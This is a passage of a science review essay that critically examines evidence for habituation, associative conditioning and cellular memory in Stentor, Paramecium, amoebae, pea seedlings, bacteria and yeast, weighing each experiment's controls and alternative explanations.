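### Does faster relearning need a second memory?

*A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* (2026), a Harvard study in *eLife*, used far more cells. Each cell received 60 taps, rested, and then received 60 more. The taps were one, two or three minutes apart, and the rest lasted one, two, three or five hours, making 12 conditions. Testing 100 cells in each condition produced 144,000 responses. The researchers fitted a falling Hill curve to each cell's responses in each series of 60 taps, with separate values for the starting level,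 the final level, the steepness and the number of taps needed to get halfway down.

The results support sudden switching, but mainly for taps a minute apart. In one such condition, the typical Hill exponent was 11.6, and the typical cell was halfway through its decline after 11 taps. A cell with those values declines mostly between about the 9th and 13th taps. At longer intervals, the exponents were mostly between 2 and 4, so the decline was much more gradual.

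Cells took about the same number of taps to get halfway down at all three intervals (11.0, 11.8 and 13.1), and ended up at similar levels. The single leaky integrator predicts a clearly lower final level for frequent taps, so it does badly even on the part of hallmark 4 it was supposed to explain. But recovery was weaker after longer intervals. After an hour's rest, the first response of the second series was 70% of the original for taps a minute apart, 47% for two minutes and 33% for three. The series with longer intervals also lasted longer, since every cell received 60 taps, but a single trace still can't explain the weaker recovery, because the extra time would only have let more of it leak away.

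Even 70% is slow compared with the 2023 experiment, in which most cells recovered within 15 minutes. Those cells had received 30 taps instead of 60. If the extra taps delayed recovery, that would be subliminal accumulation (hallmark 6). However, the two groups also used different equipment, so the comparison is only suggestive.

When taps came a minute apart, with an hour's rest between series, cells needed 36% fewer taps in the second series for their response to fall halfway. But they also started that series at a lower response level, so they might just not have fully recovered from the first. To tell which, the researchers compared how fast the response was falling at the same response level in each series. In the single-integrator model with d = 0.8, a response of 0.8 means that x is 0.25. The next tap raises x to 1, so the response drops to 0.5, whichever series the cell is in. If only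 one trace exists, plotting speed against response level should therefore give the same curve for both series, with the second starting further down it. The curves differed in all 12 conditions. The researchers concluded that a second, slower memory controls how quickly the cell habituates.

One reviewer had suspected that potentiation in *Stentor* was only incomplete recovery, and found this analysis convincing. The reviewer also asked about an odd-looking curve for taps two minutes apart and an hour's rest. The researchers replied that the fitted exponent for that curve was below 1, which makes it start steeply instead of flat. The second reviewer thought readers would need more help following the argument about potentiation, and the researchers promised clearer explanations and more open-ended claims about how potentiation decays.

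The odd curve also points to a limitation of the method. The researchers calculated the speeds from fitted Hill curves, and a Hill curve with an exponent above 1 always starts flat. A second series that begins at a lower level will therefore start flat where the first series was already falling, whatever kind of memory the cell has. The method itself thus produces some of the difference between the two series, although this effect would make the second series look slower at first, not faster.

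A sharp threshold is a bigger problem for the argument. Suppose each tap adds 1 to a trace that barely fades between taps, and a cell stops contracting once the trace reaches 10. A fresh cell needs ten taps to habituate. If the trace has fallen to 4 after a long rest, the cell responds as fully as a fresh one but needs only six. A cell with only one memory can therefore seem to recover fully and still relearn faster. The researchers acknowledge that their argument fails if the response stays the same over some range of the trace, and their finding of abrupt switching suggests this may happen when taps are a minute apart.

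The case for a second memory is still fairly good, because a single leaking trace, with or without a threshold, can't explain why cells recover faster after frequent taps. Cells that recovered more were also no more or less likely to show strong potentiation, which suggests that different processes control recovery and potentiation. The researchers propose testing for a second memory directly by interrupting the taps, restoring the response to its original level by some other means, and seeing whether the cell still habituates faster.

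### What changes inside the cell?

A cell could build up a slow trace by making a protein. *Engineering Basal Cognition* (Pla-Mauri and Solé, 2026) describes a gene circuit designed to make *E. coli* habituate this way, and tests it in simulation. A chemical signal switches on two genes, one for a green fluorescent protein and one for a repressor that blocks the fluorescent protein's gene. The fluorescent protein carries a tag that makes the cell break it down 100 times faster than the repressor. Between pulses of the signal, the fluorescence disappears but most of the repressor remains, so each flash is dimmer than the last. Because the memory in this circuit consists of newly made protein, a cell that couldn't make protein couldn't form it.

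*Stentor* seems to differ from animals, whose memory tends to suffer when drugs stop their cells from making proteins. In *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026) gave cells one of two such drugs, cycloheximide or puromycin, and the treated cells habituated faster and remembered for longer. UCSF, where the researchers work, reports that they had expected *Stentor* to need new proteins too.

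This fits Rajan and Marshall's model, in which taps inactivate the receptors that detect them and the cell recovers by making new ones. A cell that can't make replacements runs out of working receptors sooner and stays without them for longer. Marshall, the senior author of the 2026 study, said biologists had assumed that "forming a memory meant making a molecule, and forgetting meant losing it". In *Stentor*, forming a memory may instead mean losing working receptors, and forgetting may mean making new ones.

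The researchers also measured which proteins and gene transcripts changed as cells learned and forgot. Several of the candidate proteins bind calcium or add and remove phosphate groups. One group resembled CaMKII, a calcium-activated enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins. Animal neurons use CaMKII to adjust the sensitivity of their surface receptors. Adding calcium to the water improved habituation in *Stentor*, while drugs that block the enzymes that add or remove phosphate groups made it worse. One of these drugs, KN-93, made habituation slower and weaker.

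In the proposed mechanism, a tap lets calcium into the cell, and the calcium activates CaMKII. CaMKII then adds phosphate groups to the touch receptors, or to something that controls them, which makes the cell less sensitive to the next tap. Wood had suggested in the 1980s that phosphate groups might alter the receptor channel. But KN-93, which inhibits CaMKII, also blocks some calcium channels, so its effect could come from reduced calcium entry instead. Nobody has identified the receptor molecule, and the proposal does not explain how so many receptors could change together suddenly enough to produce a switch.

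Drugs can also weaken cells in general, and a sick cell that contracts less would seem to habituate quickly and remember for a long time. This could explain the results with cycloheximide and puromycin, but not those with KN-93, because cells on that drug kept contracting longer. Testing the drugged cells with hard taps or light would help separate sickness from memory.

Marshall suggests that neurons may have inherited this mechanism from single cells that could already learn. This is possible, but cells use calcium and phosphate groups to control many processes, so finding both in *Stentor* and in neurons is only weak evidence that learning in the two has a common origin.

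The results suggest that *Stentor* needs gene expression to forget but not to learn. Rajan and colleagues also cite older work showing that another ciliate, *Spirostomum*, can habituate without a nucleus, and therefore without making new transcripts from its nuclear genes. So the habituation that researchers have found in models of gene networks probably doesn't explain how these cells habituate to taps. Rajan and colleagues found that the memory can persist in the daughter cells after a *Stentor* divides. This doesn't require a change in gene expression either, because the daughters could inherit the altered receptors.

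The slower memory behind potentiation could still involve genes. It lasts for hours, which is long enough for a cell to make new proteins, and the drug results concern ordinary habituation. Eckert and colleagues suggest that memories lasting for days may depend on gene expression, but they know of no sign that habituation lasts that long in a single cell.

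## Has Pavlovian conditioning been shown in organisms without neurons?

Pavlovian conditioning requires an organism to link two stimuli, whereas a *Stentor* that stops contracting when tapped repeatedly has changed its response to only one. According to *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, most biologists came to accept during the twentieth century that single cells could change in this way but could not be conditioned. They explained away contrary experiments or judged them impossible to reproduce. Much of the argument has been about *Paramecium*, especially Beatrice Gelber's experiments with a baited wire.

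### The baited wire

Gelber began training *Paramecium aurelia* while she was a psychology student at Indiana University. She held a wire in the culture for 15 seconds at a time and baited it with bacteria in only every third training trial. After training, more of the cells clung to a clean wire than before, an increase not seen in cells exposed only to the bare wire.

The psychologist Donald Jensen offered two other explanations in 1957. The first was that bacteria make *Paramecium* more likely to stick to any surface, perhaps because the bacteria release carbon dioxide. He showed that cells attached to the bottom of a slide more often after he added bacteria, but he didn't use a wire, and Gelber failed to reproduce his result. His second explanation was leftover food, since samples from near the wire contained many bacteria after training but samples from further away did not.

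Gelber replied that she had routinely stirred the slide between trials, and Jensen answered that her stirring was too weak to disperse the bacteria. She also objected that his bacteria were several orders of magnitude more concentrated than hers and were in distilled water instead of culture fluid. This was a fair complaint, since his samples may show only that a very concentrated bait leaves a lot of food behind.

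Some of Gelber's later results are hard to explain by leftover food alone. Trained cells did not approach the wire in the dark, although the smell of bacteria should attract them with or without light. Darkness might also change how the cells swim, however. Cells still responded three hours after training if the trials had been far apart, but not if they had been close together. Animals show the same spacing effect. But widely spaced trials also take longer, which gives any leftover bacteria more time to multiply.

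She also reported that the response could grow stronger for a while after training before it declined, and could last up to 12 hours. Psychologists see similar rises in animals and call them reminiscence. Bacteria in the dish could produce the same curve if they multiplied at first and the cells then ate them.

In 1958, Katz and Deterline repeated Gelber's experiment and got her result. They then stirred the culture vigorously after the last training trial, and the trained response disappeared. They concluded that a patch of bacteria near the wire had been attracting the cells. Most later reviews that mentioned Gelber dismissed her work for similar reasons, including *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* in 2014.

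Gershman and colleagues think the stirring result could instead be a sign of learning. Stirring spread bacteria throughout the dish, so the wire no longer predicted food, just as the tone in Rescorla's experiments predicted nothing when shocks were equally likely with or without it. This is possible, but the dish was stirred only once, at the end of training, while animals in such experiments usually get many unsignalled shocks. The psychologist James McConnell raised a simpler objection in 1966. He pointed out that even a well-trained rat might not run a maze immediately after being shaken, and that Katz and Deterline had not checked how vigorous stirring affects a *Paramecium*.

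Gershman and colleagues conclude that Gelber's experiments convincingly demonstrated Pavlovian conditioning. That seems too strong, because none of these results distinguishes a memory in the cell from an effect of food in the water. Her critics did not show that food was the cause either. Gershman told The Scientist that the idea of learning in single-celled creatures "still doesn't go down well" with some *Paramecium* biologists.

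### Vibration and shock

*Classical conditioning in paramecia* (Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid, 1979) describes an experiment that avoids this problem because it used electric shocks instead of food. The researchers sucked single cells of *Paramecium caudatum* into glass tubes 10 millimetres long, put an electrode in each end, and placed the tube on a loudspeaker. In each trial, the speaker vibrated for four seconds, and a shock accompanied the last two. A shocked *Paramecium* jerks backwards and spins. The researchers counted either movement as a conditioned response if it occurred during the first two seconds, before the shock began.

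They gave each cell a score for how much its responses increased over ten trials. They weighted the trials −9, −7, −5 and so on up to +9, added the weights of the trials in which the cell responded, and divided the total by √330, or about 18.2. A cell that responds every time scores zero, because it has not changed. A cell that responds only in the last five trials gets the highest possible score, (1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9)/18.2 = 1.38.

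The main comparison used three groups of ten cells:

| Group | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Vibration and shock together | 0.70 |
| Vibration and shock seven seconds apart | −0.11 |
| Same cells' first phase: seven seconds apart | −0.02 |
| Same cells' second phase: together | 0.39 |

The last two rows describe one group, which the researchers trained twice. They included it to address Rescorla's objection to explicitly unpaired groups. These cells later acquired the response, so Hennessey and colleagues suggested that the cells had probably not learned to treat the vibration as a safety signal. But they scored only 0.39, compared with 0.70 for cells that had pairings from the start. This slower learning is consistent with the vibration having become a safety signal, though the ten earlier shocks might also have tired the cells.

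The researchers then compared 15 truly random controls with 15 cells that received vibration and shock together at irregular intervals. The paired cells responded more than the controls during training and during ten further vibrations without shock.

In another experiment, the speaker alternated between 300 and 500 hertz, and only one frequency came with a shock. Responses increased only to whichever frequency was paired with the shock. A merely sensitized cell should have responded more to both.

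This experiment is much better evidence than its reputation suggests. Fernando and colleagues, for example, wrote that it had not ruled out pseudo-conditioning, in which exposure to the shock increases the response to the vibration even without pairing. The experiment included unpaired and random groups to rule this out.

The timing poses a subtler problem, however. Each vibration began 16 seconds after the previous shock ended in the paired group, but only seven seconds after it in the explicitly unpaired group. The random schedule also put some vibrations soon after a shock, and when the two frequencies alternated, the safe one always came in the trial right after a shock. If a shock makes a *Paramecium* less responsive for about ten seconds, the controls would respond less even if no cell had learned to link vibration with shock. This can't be the whole explanation, because responses in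 the paired group also rose from a low level. But repeated shocks could have made all the cells more sensitive to vibration, and the control cells may not have shown it because they had been shocked too recently. Longer gaps between trials would allow both groups to be tested the same length of time after a shock.

Scoring was another weakness. An experimenter judged by eye whether each cell had jerked or spun. In the first experiment, the increase in responses was statistically significant at 400 and 500 hertz but not at 300 hertz, where responses were easiest to see. Movements at the two higher frequencies were faster and shorter. The researchers later chose 350 hertz as a compromise, and when they rescored responses from videotape, the results were about the same.

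They also tested memory after 24 hours. They moved each cell to a drop of filtered medium, stored it there overnight and then trained it again. Cells trained on the first day responded more on the second than cells that weren't. Because the drop was new, a trace left in the original water can't explain the difference. But each group had only five cells. The comparison cells had also received no shocks on the first day, so what lasted could be the association or simply an effect of the shocks.

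### Other attempts with *Paramecium*

In the 1930s, Bramstedt and Soest tried to condition *Paramecium* with shock or heat. Later attempts gave inconsistent results, and Grabowski argued in 1939 that changes in the chemistry of the medium might explain the apparent learning. This is a particular risk with *Paramecium*, since heating or electrifying one part of a small dish can change the chemistry there. In 2006, Armus and colleagues reported that *Paramecium* had learned to associate light with the location of a mild electrical stimulus that attracted it. *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms* describes the result as a learned preference for a level of illumination.

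Another series of experiments tested whether cells learn from the results of their own movements, which is operant rather than Pavlovian conditioning. When researchers sucked a *Paramecium* into a narrow tube, it escaped faster with practice, usually by swimming down and out of the bottom. Hinkle and Wood tried this with *Stentor* in 1994 but moved the exit to the top. The cells still swam downwards more and more, away from the exit, so they had not learned where it was. *Attempts to retreat from a dead-ended long capillary by backward swimming*, a 2014 study of *Paramecium*, notes that few attempts at operant conditioning in protozoa have succeeded by the criteria used for animals.

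### Amoebae in an electric field

*Amoeba proteus* crawls towards the negative electrode, or cathode, in a strong electric field. It also crawls towards certain peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. De la Fuente and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*, used the field as the conditioned stimulus and a peptide as the unconditioned one. During training, they put the peptide at the positive electrode, or anode, so that the two stimuli drew the cell in opposite directions. When they then switched on the field without the peptide, many trained cells crawled towards the anode, whereas untrained amoebae crawl towards the cathode.

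The new behaviour lasted 44 minutes on average, and the researchers found something similar in a second species, *Metamoeba leningradensis*. *Cell Motility and Cancer*, a review, reports that the experiments used more than 700 cells across all conditions and a field of about 300 to 600 millivolts per millimetre. A follow-up from the same laboratory, *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms*, added a third species and analysed the paths of more than 2,000 cells.

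With this many cells, the result is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less clear that the amoebae learned an association. The field was never a neutral stimulus, since it already had a strong effect in the opposite direction. This is like teaching a dog to approach something it used to run from. It would still be associative learning if the pairing caused the change, but other things can also reverse an amoeba's direction.

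One possible explanation is that the cell keeps moving in the direction it was already going. An amoeba that has been crawling towards the anode for a while has its front at that end and its internal machinery arranged to match, so it might continue that way when the field returns. Researchers could check this by swapping the electrodes between training and testing. A cell that had linked the anode with the peptide would turn round, while one that was just carrying on would not.

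The peptide might also change how the cell responds to electric fields. Signals from the peptide's receptors presumably affect some of the same machinery as the field, and the effect could last for a while after the peptide is gone. A group that received the peptide and the field separately would test this, as long as the interval between the peptide and the final test was the same as in the paired group.

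The comparison also has to include every trained cell. During training, some amoebae follow the peptide and others follow the field. If researchers tested only those that went to the anode, they would select cells with an unusually weak or reversed response to the field, some of which might go to the anode again without having learned anything.

### Weak taps before strong ones

Early work on *Stentor* provides little evidence of Pavlovian conditioning. *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* describes a report that *Stentor* contracted in response to light after researchers had paired light with shock. The experiment had no group that received shocks alone, so it can't rule out sensitization.

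In 2026, Doan, Theroux, Ramdas and Gershman reported a new experiment in the preprint *Associative learning in the protozoan Stentor coeruleus*. They gave the cells a weak tap, which made only a modest share of them contract, one second before a strong tap. They repeated the pair every 45 seconds, about how long a contracted cell takes to stretch out again. Cells contract so fast that the one-second gap is enough to tell which tap a cell is responding to. Gershman Lab's *Working papers* provides the code and data.

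According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, the researchers used a few dozen cells. Over roughly the first ten trials, the cells became more likely to contract at the weak tap. The response then gradually weakened, although the strong tap continued. Gershman said the result surprised him because there was no earlier evidence of associative learning in this species.

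Habituation alone can't explain why the response to the weak tap rose at first, because it would make the response fall from the start. An association between the two taps could explain the rise, because if the weak tap came to signal the strong one, the cell would contract before the strong tap arrived. Habituation to the weak tap might later overcome the association and make the response fall. The fall still counts slightly against this explanation, because a dog normally keeps salivating at a bell for as long as food follows it.

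Sensitization could also produce a rise followed by a fall. In animals, repeating a strong stimulus often makes responses grow at first and shrink later. The strong taps might likewise have made *Stentor* contract at any tap for the first few minutes. Refractor describes only cells that received the paired taps. The rise is evidence of association only to the extent that it exceeds the rise in cells that received the same weak and strong taps far apart.

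That control is awkward to run in *Stentor* because a contracted cell can't respond to another tap until it has extended again. With 45 seconds between pairs, a weak tap halfway between two strong ones would reach many cells while they were still contracted. Those cells would fail to respond, making the paired group seem to have learned more than it had. A fair comparison would need at least 90 seconds per trial, with the weak tap delivered when cells in both groups were fully extended.

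A few dozen cells is also a small sample for a response this variable. When the same laboratory studied habituation, it found that several dozen cells were too few for reproducible measurements and that it needed several hundred. On the other hand, the laboratory has published a negative result. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* reports that flatworms, which have neurons, didn't acquire a robust conditioned response to any of several pairs of stimuli, even though flatworm conditioning was famous in the 1960s.

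### Pea seedlings and the trouble with replication

Plants have no neurons either, and the best-known claim of Pavlovian conditioning in a plant shows how much a result can depend on one laboratory's set-up. In *Learning by association in plants* (2016), Monica Gagliano and colleagues grew pea seedlings at the bottom of Y-shaped tubes, so that each had to grow into one arm or the other. For three days, a breeze from a fan came before blue light. The fan was on the same arm as the light for some seedlings and on the opposite arm for others. The researchers then tested the seedlings with the fan alone.

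Seedlings tested without a fan all grew towards the arm where the light had last been. Among trained seedlings tested with a fan, 62% of one group and 69% of the other grew instead into the arm where the fan predicted light, so they seemed to have learned to associate the breeze with light.

Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with more seedlings and had the results analysed by people who didn't know how each plant had been treated. In *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants* (2020), he reported that the fan had no such effect. Gagliano and colleagues replied that his protocol was unsuitable for testing associative learning, and Markel published a response defending his conclusion.

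The finding that 62% of seedlings grew away from the last light is striking if untrained seedlings always grow towards it, but if they pick an arm more or less at random, 62% is not far from the 50% expected by chance. In the replication, too, a failure to learn means little if light didn't reliably attract the seedlings, because it would not then have been a working unconditioned stimulus. The original experiment therefore needs to be repeated in a set-up where untrained seedlings reliably follow the light, with scorers who don't know how each seedling was trained.

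Failed replications can be wrong. In 1906, the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described how *Stentor roeseli* responds to repeated irritation with a series of different avoidance behaviours, such as bending away, contracting and finally detaching. Reynierse and Walsh could not reproduce this in 1967, and experts largely dismissed Jennings's account. But Reynierse and Walsh had used a different species of *Stentor*, and when Dexter and colleagues tested *S. roeseli* in 2019, they confirmed the behaviour. Nobody has yet confirmed the pea result in a similar way.

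### How the experiments compare

| Experiment | Controls | Repetition by others | Longest memory reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gelber, *Paramecium* and baited wire | No training; bare wire | Katz and Deterline got the effect, but it disappeared after stirring | 12 hours |
| Hennessey and colleagues, *Paramecium*, vibration and shock | Explicitly unpaired; truly random; second frequency without shock | Gershman and colleagues cite none | 24 hours, against cells without shocks on the first day |
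| De la Fuente and colleagues, amoebae, field and peptide | Untrained cells go to the cathode | The same laboratory repeated it in three species | 44 minutes on average |
| Doan and colleagues, *Stentor*, weak and strong taps | Refractor describes only paired cells | None yet | Response fell during training |
| Gagliano and colleagues, peas, fan and light | Trained seedlings without a fan in the test | Markel found no effect | Test followed three days of training |

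Gershman (2022), in *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity*, judged that the evidence as a whole makes a strong case for learning in single cells, although its mechanisms are poorly understood. This is clearly right for habituation, but the case for Pavlovian conditioning depends heavily on the 1979 experiment, which has the best controls in the table but tested only 10 to 15 cells per group. The experiment would be inexpensive to repeat because it needed little more than a microscope, a loudspeaker and a source of mild shocks. A new version could use a few hundred cells, leave the same time between shock and vibration in every group, and use software to score the jerks from video. To test whether the association itself lasts overnight, it would also need to store cells that had received unpaired shocks.

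## Do bacteria, yeasts and animal body cells learn from their past?

Most research on bacteria and yeasts tests something simpler than conditioning, which is whether a cell's past affects how it responds now. It nearly always does. *Memory in Microbes* counts every such effect as memory, though it acknowledges that some may be unavoidable physical consequences of what happened to the cell, which some people would call insignificant. By this broad definition, bacteria obviously have memory, so it is more useful to ask what in the cell stores a trace of past events and how long the trace lasts.

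| What holds the trace | Example | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Methyl groups on receptors | *E. coli* swimming towards food | Seconds |
| Potassium channels that stay open | *Bacillus subtilis* after a flash of blue light | At least three hours |
| Leftover proteins | *E. coli* returning to lactose | Up to about ten generations |
| Iron | *E. coli* swarming over a surface | Four generations, and gone by the seventh |
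| Links between genes | Microbes that prepare for a change before it comes | Until evolution removes them |

A trace of the past can also be outside the cells. Bacteria use up nutrients, change the acidity of their surroundings and release chemicals. ISME's *Bacterial 'memory' lives outside the cell* (2025) describes research on how such changes affect later microbes. Gelber's experiments were hard to interpret because the trace could have been outside the cells.

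### Seconds: receptors that track the recent past

*E. coli* swims in straight runs of about a second, separated by tumbles that leave it pointing in a random direction. It compares the present concentration of food with that of a few seconds ago, because it is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends reliably. It tumbles less when the concentration is rising.

When food molecules bind to the cell's receptors, an enzyme attached to the receptors becomes less active and the cell tumbles less. Other enzymes then gradually add methyl groups to the receptors, which cancels the effect. If the concentration falls, the cell removes methyl groups again. In a simplified model, let L be the logarithm of the food concentration and m the methylation level, scaled to the same units:

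dm/dt = (L − m)/τ

reduction in tumbling ∝ L − m

Here m is a leaky integrator that follows L with a delay of about τ. In a constant concentration, m catches up with L and the cell tumbles at its usual rate. If the cell swims up a gradient and L rises by 0.02 per second, m lags behind it by 0.02τ. With τ = 5 seconds, the gap is 0.1, so the food is about 10% more concentrated than the level stored in the methyl groups. A larger τ makes the gap bigger and easier to detect, but the cell then takes longer to respond after turning the wrong way.

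Gosztolai and Barahona (2019), in *Cellular memory enhances bacterial chemotactic navigation in rugged environments*, simulated cells swimming through fluctuating food concentrations. Memory helped the cells most when it lasted about as long as the fluctuations they met. A review, *Bacterial memory in antibiotic resistance evolution and nanotechnology in evolutionary biology*, mistakenly presents this simulation result as an observation of real *E. coli*. It also files the result under "transcriptional memory", although the memory relies on adding methyl groups to a receptor, which doesn't involve transcription.

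This kind of navigation, called chemotaxis, is a clear example of memory without much learning. Once the methylation of its receptors has adjusted to current conditions, the cell keeps no record of earlier ones.

### Hours: ion channels

Like neurons, bacteria keep a voltage across their membranes, with the inside negative. In 2020, Bialecka-Fornal, Yang and colleagues used light to change this voltage in biofilms of *Bacillus subtilis*, which are dense communities of bacteria living on a surface (*Encoding membrane potential-based memory within a microbial community*). After five seconds of blue light, the inside of the exposed cells became more negative within minutes and stayed that way while the researchers watched, for more than three hours.

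The researchers checked that the light had not killed the cells. Dyes that enter cells with leaky membranes gave no sign of death, and the cells returned to their resting voltage when given the nutrient glutamine. The light no longer had this effect when the researchers surrounded the cells with extra potassium, which would stop potassium from flowing out, but it still worked with extra sodium. It also had no noticeable effect on bacteria without the gene for YugO, the species' only known potassium channel. The light therefore seems to open these channels and let potassium out.

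The flash also changed how the cells later responded to potassium. When the researchers raised the potassium concentration outside the cells from 8 to 150 millimolar, unexposed cells actively opened their channels and became more negative, while exposed cells became less negative. The two regions kept responding in opposite directions as the researchers switched between the two concentrations. This is better evidence of memory than a lasting change in voltage alone, because the flash affected how the cells responded to a new event.

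Bialecka-Fornal and colleagues say their mathematical model predicted that the change would persist. But they assumed in the model that light makes a fraction of the channels stay open, so the prediction follows almost directly. The experiments don't show how a brief flash could keep a channel open for hours. The researchers suggest that the same kind of memory could explain why some cells in a biofilm repeatedly take part in its natural electrical signals. That would give the memory a natural function, though in these experiments they created it with light.

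Even dormant cells can keep this sort of record. *B. subtilis* forms spores that can survive for years without growing. *Electrochemical potential enables dormant spores to integrate environmental signals* reports that short pulses of nutrients made individual spores release stored electrochemical potential in steps while they stayed dormant. Each release brings the spore closer to waking, even if no single pulse is enough to wake it. The researchers studied thousands of spores and could change when the spores woke by interfering with potassium flow.

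### Generations: inherited proteins and iron

Leftover proteins can help a cell resume growth sooner when an old food source returns. Lambert and Kussell (2014), in *Memory and Fitness Optimization of Bacteria under Fluctuating Environments*, switched *E. coli* between glucose and lactose. Bacteria usually stop growing for a while after a switch to lactose because they have to make the proteins for using it. When lactose returned after one to ten generations, the pause was much shorter because the cells had inherited these proteins from ancestors that had used lactose.

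A growth model in *Evolutionary learning of microbial populations in partially predictable environments* (2025) suggests why even a small inheritance helps. The cell needs the new food to make the proteins that process that food, so at first the amount of protein φ grows in proportion to itself, at a rate k. The time to reach a working level φ* is then about:

lag = (1/k)·ln(φ*/φ₀)

where φ₀ is the amount at the start. Each division away from lactose halves φ₀ and so adds 0.69/k to the lag. With k at 2 per hour, that is about 21 minutes per generation. After ten generations only a thousandth of the protein remains, and the cell's background production probably matters more.

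Lambert and Kussell also found hysteresis in the same bacteria. Gene expression continued after they removed the chemical that had triggered it. So *E. coli* can both inherit old proteins and keep making them.

Yeast has a similar memory of galactose. Cells whose ancestors used this sugar a few generations ago switch on the genes for using it faster than other yeast cells do. The memory is in the cytoplasm, although biologists had suspected a lasting change to the packaging of the DNA. In 2007, Zacharioudakis, Gligoris and Tzamarias merged cells so that a nucleus with no history of galactose sat in cytoplasm from a cell that had one, and the genes in that nucleus also switched on quickly. They traced the memory to Gal1, one of the proteins that yeast makes when it uses galactose.

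A cell can also inherit a shortage of iron. Bhattacharyya, Bhattarai and Pfannenstiel (2023), in *A Heritable Iron Memory Enables Decision-Making in Escherichia coli*, studied swarming, in which bacteria travel together across a surface. In more than 10,000 tests of single cells, those with little iron started swarming earlier and swarmed better. A cell's descendants kept its swarming potential for four generations and had lost it by the seventh. Artificially changing the cells' iron levels made the memory last much longer, which is good evidence that iron is part of the mechanism and not just a sign of it.

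The timing fits a surplus of iron that is diluted as cells grow and divide, since 6% of it would remain after four divisions and under 1% after seven. But a cell with too little iron would have to take up more to lose its memory, because dilution can't correct a shortage.

It is less clear how much of this memory comes from experience. Cells' iron levels already differ before any swarming, and low-iron cells swarm first, so a sample taken from a swarm would contain many of them even if swarming had no effect on the cells. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report that swarming also reinforces the memory. Iron levels are also linked to biofilm formation and antibiotic tolerance, and the American Society for Microbiology's *Do Microbes Have Memory?* notes that this memory seems less specific than others in microbes. In that respect it resembles a general state, such as hunger, more than a memory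 of a particular event.

Some inherited states last too long for simple dilution to explain. Faigenbaum-Romm, Yedidi and colleagues (2025) developed Microcolony-seq, which measures gene expression in a tiny colony grown from one bacterium, before its descendants have lost that bacterium's state. Geddes (2025) reports in *Microbes with memory* that the inherited state can last up to 20 generations. By then, dilution would leave each cell with less than a millionth of any protein left over from the first bacterium, so the cells must keep renewing the state, as a toggle switch does.

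*Uncovering phenotypic inheritance from single cells with Microcolony-seq* reports that the method revealed two groups of bacteria in urine from a patient with an infection, and that 72% of the bacteria could not grow when iron was scarce. The difference between the groups disappeared after the bacteria grew overnight, whereas a difference due to mutation would probably have survived. A hospital laboratory that grows bacteria overnight before testing them may therefore erase the state they were in inside the patient.

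### History and survival

A bacterium's history can affect whether a drug kills it. *Stress History Establishes a Transient Tolerant State That Shapes Antibiotic Survival* (2026) followed single bacteria as they started growing again, and found that many temporarily slowed down. The slowdown helped them survive beta-lactams, the family of antibiotics that includes penicillin, and was much more common after starvation than after steady growth.

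*History-dependent physiological adaptation to lethal genetic modification under antibiotic exposure* describes a cleaner comparison, in which researchers used light to delete an antibiotic resistance gene from *E. coli*. If the antibiotic was already present, all the cells grew more slowly within five to seven generations, but some then recovered without further mutations. If the researchers deleted the gene ten hours or more before adding the antibiotic, no cells recovered. Both groups had lost the same gene, so the different outcomes came from the order of events. Leftover resistance protein may have given the first group time to adjust.

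A population's memory can also differ from that of its cells. According to ZME Science, researchers gave *Caulobacter crescentus*, a water bacterium, a mild dose of salt and later a more dangerous one. The first dose protected individually exposed cells for about 30 minutes, but whole populations for up to two hours. The researchers explained this by a delay in cell division. If the salt delays every cell, many of them later reach the same stage of growth together. If cells also survive salt better at some stages than at others, the population's survival will rise and fall as its cells move through those stages, without any individual cell needing to keep a record for two hours.

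### Can bacteria learn how fast their food changes?

In 2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Georgia Tech reported learning in single bacteria in the journal *PRX Life*, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain*. They kept *E. coli* in a "mother machine", a device that traps single cells in tiny channels while fresh medium flows past, and switched the medium between rich and poor. Cells that had experienced fast cycles adapted to a change more quickly than cells that had experienced slow ones. The first author, Josiah Kratz, concludes that cells can distinguish between different frequencies of change, which would take a more complex memory than anyone had shown before.

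A preprint of the study, *Power-law memory governs bacterial adaptation and learning in fluctuating environments*, reports from growth measurements that the cells adapted on several timescales at once, with no single one dominating. The researchers explain this with a model in which the influence of a past event fades as a power of time. This is much slower than the exponential decay of leftover protein in a leaky integrator.

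Several exponential traces together can imitate a power law. Suppose a cell has four groups of ribosomes, which take about 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 time units to settle after a change, and contribute to the trace in the proportions 1, 0.32, 0.1 and 0.03. The combined trace looks like this, next to a single exponential that takes 10 time units:

| Time since the event | Four groups together | One group |
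|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.00005 |

Kratz, Wang and colleagues present the ribosome mechanism as a proposal in *Multi-timescale adaptation and emergent learning in single bacterial cells*. Growth data can support it only indirectly, because other slow processes could produce the same curve. As the cell grows, new ribosomes would also dilute the old ones, which should limit how many generations such a memory can span.

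The researchers did test another of the model's predictions, that cells that adapt quickly would grow more slowly than they otherwise could, and confirmed it in experiments with pulses of nutrients. Another group had already found a similar slowdown. *A distinct growth physiology enhances bacterial growth under rapid nutrient fluctuations* reports that bacteria grew more slowly when their food supply fluctuated than when it stayed steady at the same average concentration, even when the food changed within seconds.

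The difference between fast and slow cycles may have a simpler explanation. In an earlier model, Kratz and Banerjee, in *Dynamic proteome trade-offs regulate cell size and growth in fluctuating nutrient conditions*, found that cells readapt quickly after a short interruption because they change their proteins slowly. A cell that has spent five minutes in poor medium still has most of its proteins for rich medium, whereas a cell that has spent five hours there has replaced many of them. Cells in fast cycles could therefore readapt sooner without having registered how often the food changes. To test this, researchers could hold cells from fast and slow cycles in the same poor medium for the same long time, then switch them all to rich medium. If the cells from fast cycles still adapted sooner, the claim that they had learned something about the frequency would be much stronger.

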